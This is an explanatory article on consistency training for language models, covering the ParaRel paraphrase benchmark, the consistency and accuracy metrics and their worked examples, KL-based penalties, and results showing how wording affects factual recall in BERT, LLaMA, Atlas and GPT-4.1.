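# Consistency training across paraphrased prompts, and what it does to factual recall in language models

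## Asking a language model for a fact in different words

Consistency training is a family of methods for making a language model give the same answer to a question however it is worded. A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each word is at some position in a text. Training on very large collections of text leaves many facts in the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A user can draw on those facts by asking a question or starting a sentence, but the answer often depends on the wording. For example, a model may correctly finish "Homeland originally aired on" with Showtime but finish "Homeland premiered on" with a different television network.

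Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built a test for this behaviour and proposed correcting it with a training penalty that grows as the model's predictions for different wordings diverge. Other researchers have since applied the idea to larger models that write free text. A model can give the same wrong answer to every wording, so the main question is whether such training improves factual recall (producing a fact from the model's own parameters, without consulting a document) or only makes the answers match.

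### From a prompt to a probability for every answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For the position it has to fill, the network computes a score $z_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that are all positive and add up to 1:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_v \exp(z_v)}$$

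Most tests of factual knowledge consider only the model's most probable token, but the probabilities of the other tokens help show how easily that answer could change. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) lists BERT's most probable completions for a sample of sentences. For "Adolphe Adam died in", Paris had a probability of about 61% and London, the next most probable, about 3%. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", Rome and Florence each had about 17% and Naples about 15%. The correct answer is Florence, but BERT ranked Rome first by a margin too small to show in the rounded figures. A rewording that changed the scores slightly could put Florence ahead of Rome, whereas displacing Paris in the first example would take a much larger change.

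BERT is a masked model. Its training hides words at random positions in a text, and the network learns to fill each gap from the words on both sides. Generative models, which are what people now usually mean by large language models, as Xiao and Zhu (2025) note in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, work from left to right. They predict the next token from the tokens before it, append it, and repeat, so that the probability of a whole text is a product:

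$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

This difference affects what a researcher can measure. When the answer is a single token, one pass through BERT gives the probability of every possible answer, and two answers are the same if their tokens are the same. A generative model may reply with several tokens or a whole sentence. There are too many possible sentences to list the probability of each, and the researcher has to decide whether "NBC" and "It was first shown on NBC" are the same answer. Generative models also often choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. To remove this variation, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 generative models with deterministic decoding, which involves no random choice.

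### LAMA and its single wording

The standard fill-in-the-blank test of facts is LAMA (short for Language Model Analysis), which Petroni and colleagues introduced in the same 2019 paper. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation in LAMA's main collections, the researchers wrote one template by hand, such as "X was born in Y". They replaced X with the subject and Y with a blank, then checked how highly the model ranked the right word. They gave the model no document and no further training on the task, so LAMA measures factual recall.

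Its largest collection of facts comes from T-REx, a dataset that links entries in the Wikidata knowledge base to sentences in Wikipedia. It covers 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. The larger version of BERT ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidate tokens for 32.3% of these facts. A baseline that ignored the subject and ranked words by how often they were the answer for that relation reached 22.0%. So a fair part of a model's score on such a test could come from learning only which answers are common for each relation.

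Petroni and colleagues knew that a different template sometimes gave better scores for a particular relation, so they argued that LAMA measures a lower bound on the factual knowledge in a model. That is reasonable when the goal is to find out whether a fact is in the parameters at all, but it is less reassuring for a user, who does not know which wording will work. One of the main attractions of a language model over a database is that people can query it in their own words. "Homeland premiered on [MASK]" and "Homeland originally aired on [MASK]" express the same fact, so BERT should fill the blank, marked [MASK], with "Showtime" in both.

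### How ParaRel supplies the other wordings

To test this systematically, Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a collection of 328 patterns for 38 relations. A pattern is a sentence with slots for the subject and the object, and all the patterns for one relation are paraphrases of one another. ParaRel uses the relations in LAMA's T-REx collection, except for three that were poorly defined. Each relation has between 2 and 20 patterns, averaging 8.63.

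The construction had four steps:

1. The researchers took the single LAMA pattern for each relation as a base.
2. They added patterns from LPAQA, an earlier collection that a program had generated automatically, and kept only those that were correct paraphrases.
3. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact, using a search engine called SPIKE that supports queries by sentence structure, and extracted further patterns by hand.
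4. They wrote additional paraphrases from their own linguistic expertise.

Two more experts then went through all the patterns, corrected them, and discarded any on which they could not agree.

As a check, the team asked graduate students in language processing to judge 156 candidate paraphrase pairs, mixed with 61 control pairs whose patterns came from different relations. The students' judgements matched the intended label for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the controls. These figures are probably a little high, because each pair had only one judge and the team asked judges to look again at any mismatch. But the team inspected the disagreements and repaired many of the patterns afterwards.

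Most of the variation is modest. In a sample of 100 pairs, 41 involved a synonym ("X died in Y" and "X expired at Y"), 16 a change of function words and 10 a change of tense. Elazar and colleagues call the patterns quasi-paraphrases, meaning they need not be strictly logically equivalent. For instance, ParaRel treats "X was born in Y" and "X is native to Y" as equivalent, although "native to" fits a country more naturally than a city. Some of the inconsistency ParaRel detects may therefore come from small differences in meaning.

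Elazar and colleagues restricted both the candidate answers and the facts to make the test cleaner. First, they compared only the probabilities of words that occur as right answers for the relation in question, such as Paris, London and Tokyo for places of birth. BERT learned to fill gaps with plausible words, so without this restriction it could complete "Showtime originally aired on" with "tv", which is plausible but useless as an entry in a knowledge base. The restriction makes the task easier, so any disagreement that remains is stronger evidence of inconsistency. It also means that accuracy on ParaRel is not comparable with accuracy on LAMA, where the right word had to be more probable than every other word in the shared vocabulary. Second, because BERT fills one blank with one token, they removed every fact whose answer was not a single token in all the models under test, which left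 26,813 facts.

The team also measured consistency only on relations with one right answer per subject. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that gives Albania for one wording and Bulgaria for another has not contradicted itself. The team set aside seven relations that allow several right answers, which left 31.

### Three scores on one small table

Researchers use the word "consistency" for several properties, and Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, found no commonly agreed definition. Here it means agreement between a model's answers to paraphrased prompts. Faithfulness, which work on summarisation often labels "factual consistency", is agreement between a model's output and a source document in its prompt. Logical consistency is the absence of contradiction between different statements, so a model should not complete "Birds can"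 and "Birds cannot" with the same word. Self-consistency decoding, the subject of *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), samples several lines of reasoning for one prompt and keeps the most frequent final answer.

For agreement across paraphrases, Elazar and colleagues report three scores.

- Consistency is the share of paraphrase pairs for which the model gives the same answer, right or wrong. A fact with $n$ wordings has $n(n-1)/2$ such pairs.
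- Accuracy is the share of facts that the model gets right. In their paper it refers to the original LAMA wording only.
- Consistent accuracy is the share of facts that the model gets right under every wording.

The team computes each score separately for every relation and then averages over relations, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with many.

The table below shows how the scores work. The programmes and their networks are real, but the model's answers are invented. "Originally aired on" serves as the original wording.

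| Programme (right answer) | "X originally aired on" | "X premiered on" | "X debuted on" | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland (Showtime) | Showtime | HBO | Showtime | 1 of 3 |
| Seinfeld (NBC) | NBC | NBC | NBC | 3 of 3 |
| Lost (ABC) | NBC | NBC | NBC | 3 of 3 |
| The Sopranos (HBO) | CBS | HBO | NBC | 0 of 3 |

Seven of the twelve pairs match, so consistency is 58%. The model is right about Homeland and Seinfeld on the original wording, which gives an accuracy of 50%. Only its answer for Seinfeld is right in all three columns, so consistent accuracy is 25%.

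Accuracy is also 50% on each of the other two wordings, even though switching to "premiered on" turns the answer for Homeland from right to wrong and the answer for The Sopranos from wrong to right. These changes cancel out, so comparing the totals would show no effect of wording. Faghih and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in their generative models, where accuracy typically changed little between wordings while many individual answers switched between right and wrong.

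If training makes the three answers for Homeland agree, consistency rises to 75% whichever answer they agree on. If they agree on Showtime, accuracy stays at 50% and consistent accuracy doubles from 25% to 50%. If they agree on HBO, accuracy falls to 25% and consistent accuracy stays at 25%. The consistency score is the same in both cases, so a report of improved consistency needs to include accuracy too.

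Consistent accuracy also has a weakness, since it depends on the number of wordings. If one of eight answers differs from the rest, 7 of the 28 pairs disagree and the fact's consistency falls by a quarter, but the fact no longer counts toward consistent accuracy. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only when they use the same set of paraphrases.

Faghih and colleagues use close counterparts of these scores. Their "reliable capability" is the share of questions that a model answers correctly under all wordings, and their "maximum capability" is the share it answers correctly under at least one, which would be 75% in the table above. Unlike Elazar and colleagues' consistency, their measures of disagreement on factual questions compare only grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted) and ignore which wrong answer the model gave. If a model answered CBS, NBC and ABC to three wordings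 of a question about which network aired The Sopranos, it would count as perfectly stable on those measures, since all three answers are incorrect, but as completely inconsistent on ParaRel's.

### A perfectly consistent guesser

Elazar and colleagues included a majority baseline to show how much consistency and accuracy can differ. For every relation, it gives the most common answer in the data, whatever the subject. If NBC were the most common network, the baseline would give NBC for Homeland, Seinfeld, Lost and every other show. The wording of the question doesn't affect its answer, so its consistency is 100%. Its accuracy and consistent accuracy on ParaRel are both 23.1%, because it gets each fact right under every wording or under none.

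The baseline contains no knowledge about any particular programme, person or place, yet no real model could beat its consistency score. Real models can also answer consistently without the relevant knowledge, on a smaller scale. In an example from Elazar and colleagues, the larger BERT named Microsoft as the creator of Yahoo! Messenger under three different phrasings, even though the right answer is part of the product's name.

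Comparisons between models also provide some evidence of this. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reports a negative correlation between accuracy and consistency (−0.51) among models with up to 15 billion parameters and a strong positive one (0.79) among larger models. The benchmarks were largely multiple-choice, so the result does not isolate factual recall, but it suggests that high consistency is a good sign mainly in models that are already accurate.

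### Measuring the distance between two predictions

The consistency score depends only on whether two top answers match. Training usually uses the whole distribution, so it needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

The most common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions that a model produces for two wordings, and $a$ runs over the possible answers, then

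$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Nielsen (2025), in *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*, explains the KL divergence as the average extra surprise from expecting answers to come from $Q$ when they are drawn from $P$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is also asymmetric, so swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value.

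The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry. It compares each distribution with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$, and takes the mean of the two results:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

Take a candidate set of three networks and two invented distributions for Homeland. Under "originally aired on" the model gives Showtime 50%, HBO 40% and NBC 10%. Under "premiered on" it gives Showtime 10%, HBO 80% and NBC 10%. With natural logarithms,

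$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.5 \ln 5 + 0.4 \ln 0.5 + 0.1 \ln 1 \approx 0.53$$

while the KL divergence in the opposite direction is about 0.39 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence about 0.11. If the probability of Showtime under "premiered on" shrank towards zero, $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ would grow without limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can never exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, because the average $M$ is always at least half as large as either distribution and the ratio inside the logarithm therefore never exceeds 2. A penalty based on KL can thus become very large when one wording nearly rules out an answer that another wording favours. Elazar and colleagues' penalty adds the KL divergences in both directions, which comes to about 0.92 in this example.

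A small divergence does not guarantee the same answer. With two candidates, a model that gives them 51% and 49% under one wording and 49% and 51% under another changes its top answer, although the KL divergence is only about 0.0008. A model that moves from 99% and 1% to 55% and 45% keeps its top answer, but the divergence is about 0.54. Much of the training signal will therefore come from facts where the top answer already agrees but the confidence varies. Neither formula includes the right answer, so a model can be consistently wrong without being penalized. If the model gave the wrong answer, HBO, 90% under both wordings of the Homeland question and divided the remaining 10% in the same way, both divergences would be zero.

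## How much correct knowledge is lost to wording

Consistency training does not supply right answers, so any accuracy it adds has to come from facts the model already holds but fails to produce under some wordings. Elazar and colleagues measured how many such facts there might be by testing models before any consistency training. BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, was right on 45.8% of facts in LAMA's original wording, 63.0% in at least one of ParaRel's wordings, and only 27.0% in all of them. So for 36% of the facts, BERT-base was right or wrong depending on the wording.

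Suppose training only makes the model give one answer to every wording of a fact, chosen from the answers it already gives. If it gave the right answer whenever at least one wording already produced it, accuracy would rise 17.2 points, from 45.8% to 63.0%. If it gave a wrong answer whenever the wordings disagreed, accuracy would fall 18.8 points, to 27.0%. BERT-large's accuracy is 48.1% with the original wording, and under the same assumption it could range from 29.5% to 65.7%.

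Small differences in meaning between the patterns don't explain all of this disagreement. Elazar and colleagues also looked at pairs of patterns that share vocabulary and sentence structure and differ only in details such as tense or word order. BERT-large still gave different answers for 21% of these pairs.

### Why 63% is only an upper bound

A model that gets several tries at a question will sometimes hit the right answer by luck. If it knows nothing about a fact and picks at random among $k$ candidates, independently for each of $n$ wordings, its chance of being right at least once is

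$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^n$$

If a model guesses at random among 20 candidates for each of nine wordings, about the average number in ParaRel, it has a 37% chance of giving the right answer at least once. Some relations have far fewer candidates. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* that the relation for continents has only five, which raises the chance to 87%.

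BERT's answers to different wordings are not independent, so luck contributes less than these figures suggest. The majority baseline, for example, gives the same answer to every wording, so it gains nothing from extra tries. But luck helps most on facts where the answers vary, which are the facts consistency training is meant to change. If the right answer was only one of several guesses, there is no particular reason to expect training to favor it.

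Flaws in the test add to the apparent loss. Hagström and colleagues note that the candidates for place of birth include both Glasgow and Scotland, although only one counts as right for a given person. Some patterns also produce unnatural sentences, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". Both problems lower measured consistency. A few facts had two conflicting entries, such as Sony and Nintendo for the maker of the SNES-CD.

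Training could take a model past 63% by bringing out right answers that it never ranked first, such as those that came a close second under every wording. Testing more wordings would also raise the figure. Still, 63% is more likely to overestimate than underestimate what a model reliably knows.

### Accuracy and consistency rise together

Elazar and colleagues split the facts into those that a model got right at least once and those that it never got right. BERT-large's consistency, the share of paraphrase pairs that got matching answers, was 65.2% on the first group and 48.1% on the second, so it often gave matching answers even when they were all wrong. Lucky guesses probably make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is, because a model that gives many different answers for a fact is more likely to get one right by chance, which moves that fact into the first group.

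In every model, relations with higher accuracy also tended to have higher consistency, with correlations from 0.67 for RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, to 0.82 for BERT-large. BERT-large was 92% consistent on capital cities but only 44% on ownership.

It would be easy to conclude that raising consistency will raise accuracy, but the correlation does not show this. Part of it is arithmetic, since two right answers to the same question always agree. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, worked out how strong this effect is. Let $\theta$ be the share of a problem's paraphrases that a model gets right. Two paraphrases picked at random are both right with probability $\theta^2$ and both wrong with probability $(1-\theta)^2$. Averaged over all problems, the chance that they get the same grade is

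$$P_C = \mathbb{E}\left[\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2\right] = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\theta(1-\theta)\right]$$

For a model with overall accuracy $A$, consistency is at least $1 - 2A(1-A)$. This minimum is 50% when accuracy is 50%, and 82% when accuracy is 90%. A model that is nearly always right must therefore be fairly consistent, whatever the reason for its accuracy.

Other factors may also raise both scores, such as how often a relation's facts appear in the training text. Moreover, the correlation compares different relations within one model, whereas consistency training changes the model and keeps the relations the same.

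A model can also be more consistent without being more accurate. Elazar and colleagues found that a version of RoBERTa trained on one million tokens was more consistent than one trained on 100 million (37.1% against 31.5%), but only half as accurate (11.2% against 22.1%). The first model also had far fewer parameters, so the amount of text may not be the cause. In Srikanth and colleagues' experiments, two simple classifiers reached 100% consistency on a task with two possible answers, but their accuracy was about 52%, barely above chance.

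Srikanth and colleagues' formula also gives a better estimate of how much wording matters than counting facts that a model gets right at least once. Take a model with 80% accuracy. If it gets four problems in five right under every wording and the fifth under none, $P_C$ is 100% and wording causes no errors. If it gets four fifths of the wordings right for every problem, $P_C$ is at its minimum of 68%, and all the variation comes from wording. Real models fall in between. The share of the variation in correctness that comes from wording is

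$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}{A(1-A)}$$

Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 problems. In one set, the task was to judge whether a new piece of information made a conclusion more or less likely. A RoBERTa model trained for this task had an accuracy of 84.6% and a $P_C$ of 90.1%, which puts the share due to wording at about 38%. These are reasoning problems that include the relevant context, so the figure is weak evidence about factual recall, but the same calculation would work on any set of paraphrased factual questions.

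### What BERT computes for each wording

Elazar and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of the inconsistency. Before BERT scores the possible answers, it computes a list of numbers, called a representation, for the blank. If this representation mainly encoded the fact in question, all the sentences about France's capital should produce similar representations, whatever their wording.

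The researchers plotted the representations and grouped them with a standard clustering algorithm, once with as many clusters as sentence patterns and once with as many clusters as subjects. The clusters matched the sentence patterns better than the subjects. "The capital of France is" was generally closer to "The capital of Japan is" than to another sentence about France. This was true even for capitals, where BERT-large's answers were highly consistent.

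The correlation between how well the representations clustered and how consistent the answers were was also close to zero in every model except one version of BERT-large, where it was about 0.4. Elazar and colleagues suggest that most of the distance between two representations reflects features of the sentence that do not affect the answer. If so, training a model to make whole representations more similar would be an indirect way to make its answers agree, and training on the predicted probabilities makes more sense.

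### Other languages, larger models and retrieved text

BERT is small and old, so these results may not hold for other models. In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) machine-translated ParaRel's patterns into 45 other languages, and native speakers reviewed the patterns in 11 of them. Two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, each had an average consistency of 43%, compared with 53% for mBERT in English. Poor translations may explain some of this gap, since reviewers judged 16% of the patterns they checked to be wrong. But correcting the patterns changed the results by only one or two points in a few languages.

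A model can be consistent without being correct. mBERT was about as consistent in Japanese as in English (52% and 53%), but its accuracy, averaged over all wordings, was only 15% in Japanese, compared with 35% in English. Fierro and Søgaard attribute this partly to the model repeating the same common but wrong answer. Punctuation also affected accuracy. When they removed the full stop at the end of each sentence, the English-only BERT's accuracy fell from 39% to 32%.

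Larger models are more accurate and somewhat more consistent. Hagström and colleagues tested LLaMA, a family of generative models from 2023, on a cleaned version of ParaRel with 30 relations. They also tested Atlas, which searches Wikipedia for relevant passages before answering.

| Model | Consistency | Accuracy (original wording) | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 60% | 48% | 29% |
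| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 71% | 75% | 43% |
| Atlas, 330 million parameters, without retrieved text | 60% | 41% | 24% |
| Atlas, 330 million parameters, with retrieved text | 74% | 80% | 42% |

From BERT-large to the largest LLaMA, accuracy rose by 27 points, but consistent accuracy, which requires a correct answer under every rewording, rose by only 14. LLaMA therefore had a larger share of facts that it answered correctly but not under every rewording (32%, against 19% for BERT-large). The test may explain part of this difference, because fill-in-the-blank sentences suit BERT better than a generative model.

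Atlas's results with retrieved text do not measure factual recall, because the answer may be in the passages, but they do allow a useful experiment. Hagström and colleagues took the passages that Atlas had found for one wording of a fact and supplied them with all the other wordings. Consistency rose from 74% to 79%, and consistent accuracy rose from 42% to 48%, so Atlas now answered some of the other wordings correctly. Accuracy on the original wording stayed at 80% and so did not reflect this improvement. When every wording was instead given the same passages about a different subject, consistency fell to 61% and accuracy to 42%.

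### Free-text answers

The most direct evidence on newer models comes from Faghih and colleagues. Two of their four benchmarks are sets of mathematics problems. The other two are SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. The models answered in their own words, without a list of answers to choose from. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning or stayed too close to the original wording. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 97% of a sample from SimpleQA and 98% of a sample from TruthfulQA.

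The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in the original wording, in at least one paraphrase, and in every paraphrase.

| Model | SimpleQA: original | At least one | Every | TruthfulQA: original | At least one | Every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 49.2 | 25.0 | 76.3 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 31.0 | 7.6 | 56.6 | 72.2 | 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 52.3 | 69.0 | 29.8 |
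| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 4.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 65.2 | 75.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 20.4 | 43.1 | 8.5 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy on SimpleQA was nearly the same on the original questions (38.3%) as across the paraphrases (37.4%). But when Faghih and colleagues gave each question the most common grade across its wordings, 11.3% of the questions GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly no longer counted as correct, and 7.2% of the questions it had originally failed now counted as correct. Each change affected a little over 4% of all questions, so they cancelled out almost exactly.

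Of the questions that GPT-4.1 failed in the original wording, it answered 20.4% correctly in at least one paraphrase. These make up about 13% of all questions, the most that consistency training could recover here if it only chose among existing answers. Faghih and colleagues argue that these correct answers reflect real knowledge, because a model writing free text has thousands of possible answers and will rarely guess the right one.

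Their own data show that blind guessing achieves little on SimpleQA. When the smallest Qwen3 model reasoned before answering, it gave wrong answers to about half of the paraphrases, yet it was right at least once on only 1.2% of questions. On TruthfulQA, the same model without reasoning answered 20.4% of questions correctly in the original wording and 43.1% in at least one paraphrase, so luck may play a larger part there. A stronger model can also make educated guesses by narrowing a question down to a few likely answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question from a model and often found a right answer among them, but notes that this could come from guessing rather than knowing.

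Faghih and colleagues also measured the mismatch rate, the share of questions where the grade in the original wording differs from the most common grade across wordings. It exceeded 23% in the worst cases, but much of this is not lost knowledge. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters had a mismatch rate of 23.1% on TruthfulQA, with no change in overall accuracy. In about half of those mismatches, the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer. The same was true of nearly all its mismatches on SimpleQA, where it answered only 1.1% of questions correctly. Rewording also made some larger models answer less often. GPT-3.5 gave no answer to 54% of the original SimpleQA questions and to 65% of the paraphrases.

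Faghih and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost answers without training, by telling each model to paraphrase the question several times before answering. On part of SimpleQA, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 39.4% to 41.8%, a gain of 2.4 points out of a possible 13. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it answered many questions it had previously left unanswered. GPT-4o became slightly less accurate.

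The figures for disagreement may be lower than the rates in real use. Faghih and colleagues used only machine-written paraphrases, and Srikanth and colleagues found that a RoBERTa model was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human-written ones in three of four datasets.

### Facts that stronger models store but do not recall

There is less evidence on newer models. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports that both models gave highly similar answers to reworded questions about H5N1 bird flu. But the study covered only 15 questions and measured similarity of meaning rather than correctness. Two long answers can be very similar overall and still disagree on a crucial fact.

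Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested factual recall more directly, with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the answer, then asking it to continue the text or answer a question. They counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the article, with two phrasings in each of two directions. For example, the questions in one direction ask where Oasis played their first gig, and those in the other ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

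GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they didn't reason first. Wording may account for few of these failures. Calderon and colleagues compared phrasings close to Wikipedia's with more natural ones and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. But the tests compared overall score distributions, so they could have missed gains and losses on individual questions that cancelled out, as GPT-4.1's did on SimpleQA.

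Recall of stored facts depended on how rare the fact was and on the direction of the question. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from Wikipedia's most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the article's direction and 74% when it was reversed. Training on paraphrases that all ask for the same missing item does not directly address reversed questions. Reasoning before answering helped with both rare facts and reversed questions. Without further training, it let GPT-5, Gemini 3 and similar models recall 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly.

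## The KL penalty of Elazar and colleagues, and what it did to accuracy

Elazar and colleagues tried to recover some of the facts that BERT-base produces under certain wordings but not others. They trained the model further with a loss (the number that training reduces) that combined the consistency penalty with the loss from BERT's original masked-word training. On relations that this further training had not covered, consistency rose by 5.8 percentage points and accuracy by 1.8, but most of the accuracy gain also appeared in a run without the penalty.

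### Why the penalty compares whole distributions

A network cannot learn from the obvious penalty, which is 1 when the top answers under two wordings differ and 0 when they match. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires a loss that responds to small changes, and the 1-or-0 penalty stays the same unless a top answer changes.

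Suppose BERT gives these probabilities for Homeland, with three networks as the only candidates:

| Wording | Showtime | HBO | NBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Homeland originally aired on" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "Homeland premiered on" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The top answers differ, so the penalty is 1. If a training step raised Showtime from 0.20 to 0.21 under the second wording, the two predictions would be slightly closer, but HBO would still be on top and the penalty still 1. The penalty's slope is zero, so it gives no information about which way to adjust the model. When Showtime overtakes HBO, the penalty jumps to 0.

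Elazar and colleagues therefore replaced the goal with a stricter one that changes smoothly. The new goal is for the model's whole probability distribution to be the same under every wording. Identical distributions have the same top answer, so a model that fully met the new goal would also meet the old one.

### The divergence between two wordings

The penalty adds the KL divergences in both directions, a sum that simplifies to

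$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_a \big(P(a) - Q(a)\big) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Each answer's contribution is zero or positive, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. In the Homeland example, Showtime contributes $0.4 \ln 3 \approx 0.439$, HBO contributes $0.4 \ln \tfrac{7}{3} \approx 0.339$, and NBC contributes nothing because its probability is the same in both rows. The total is 0.778 nats, the unit for divergences that use natural logarithms. It is the sum of the divergences in the two directions, which are 0.405 and 0.373.

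The penalty is zero for any distribution that both wordings share, whichever answer it favours.

The slope of the penalty shows what a training step would do. For the score of answer $a$ under the first wording, it is

$$P(a)\left[\ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)} - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)\right] + P(a) - Q(a)$$

Under "originally aired on", this gives slopes of about +0.82 for Showtime and −0.78 for HBO. Under "premiered on", the slopes are −0.69 and +0.73. Gradient descent moves each score against its slope, so it raises Showtime under "premiered on", where the model had it too low, and lowers it slightly more under "originally aired on", where the model had it right. If the two sets of scores could move freely, they would meet close to the average of the two rows, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), which puts HBO first. In a real network the wordings share parameters, so a step for one also changes the other.

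### Summing over all pairs, and a misprint

Each relation has several patterns, and Elazar and colleagues compare all of them with one another. If a relation has $N$ patterns and $Q_n$ is the prediction for pattern $n$, the penalty for one fact is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{m=n+1}^{N} \Big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_n \,\|\, Q_m) + \mathrm{KL}(Q_m \,\|\, Q_n)\Big]$$

The inner sum starts at $n+1$, so each pair counts once. (The paper uses $k$ for both the upper limit and the number of candidate answers, which are unrelated.) The formula does not divide by the number of pairs, so the penalty weighs more heavily on relations with many patterns. A relation with 2 patterns has one pair, while a relation with 20 has 190.

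Comparing all pairs also gives the majority of wordings more influence. If the example had a third wording, "Homeland debuted on", with the same probabilities as "originally aired on", the penalty would double to 1.56, because "premiered on" would differ from two wordings. The slopes for "premiered on" would also double, while those for the other two would stay the same. The wording that differs therefore moves towards the others faster than they move towards it, regardless of which answer is correct.

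The journal first printed the formula incorrectly. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Erratum* that a production error swapped the subscripts $n$ and $m$ at the end of the formula, so the printed version contained the same direction twice. The misprinted penalty would still be zero only for identical predictions, but its size would depend on the arbitrary order of the patterns. In the Homeland example, it would be 0.810 with one wording first and 0.747 with the other, instead of 0.778. The error arose in production, so it does not affect the reported results. It matters mainly to anyone who wrote code from the first printing. The formula above follows the correction.

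### Restricting the penalty to possible answers

BERT's output covers a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, few of which are possible answers to a prompt about, say, television networks. Elazar and colleagues computed the penalty only over the relation's candidate set, the same list of possible answers used in testing. They did this to protect the model's other abilities, since the penalty then does not apply to most of the vocabulary.

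The restriction also avoids penalising legitimate differences. In slides for a conference talk, Elazar and colleagues list "Seinfeld was aired on [Y]" and "[Y]'s series Seinfeld" as paraphrases. "Thursday" fits the first blank but is odd in the second, so a model that follows English usage should give the word different probabilities in the two sentences, whether or not it knows the network. Because the candidate set contains only networks, this difference isn't penalised.

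### Masked-word training on statements of fact

The second term of the loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLM}}$, is BERT's original objective. For each hidden word, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that word. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLM}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the consistency penalty.

Elazar and colleagues tried two kinds of training text, ordinary Wikipedia text and the patterns of the same relations that they used for the penalty. They chose the patterns, which worked better, but they give no scores for the Wikipedia version. According to their slides, the training used each relation's tuples of subject, pattern and object, so the text most likely consisted of complete statements such as "Homeland premiered on Showtime".

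Neither the paper nor the slides specify which words were masked in training. If "Showtime" was sometimes masked, BERT was learning the right answer under several wordings, which is ordinary supervised training on paraphrases. So the method as a whole probably used right answers for the relations in its training set, although the penalty did not.

The table below shows how the second term can change the outcome for the two original wordings, assuming that "Showtime" is the masked word in both and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The masked-word loss is the sum over the two wordings.

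| Predictions (Showtime, HBO, NBC) | Consistency penalty | Masked-word loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.78 | 2.12 | 2.51 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) for both | 0 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) for both | 0 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for both | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

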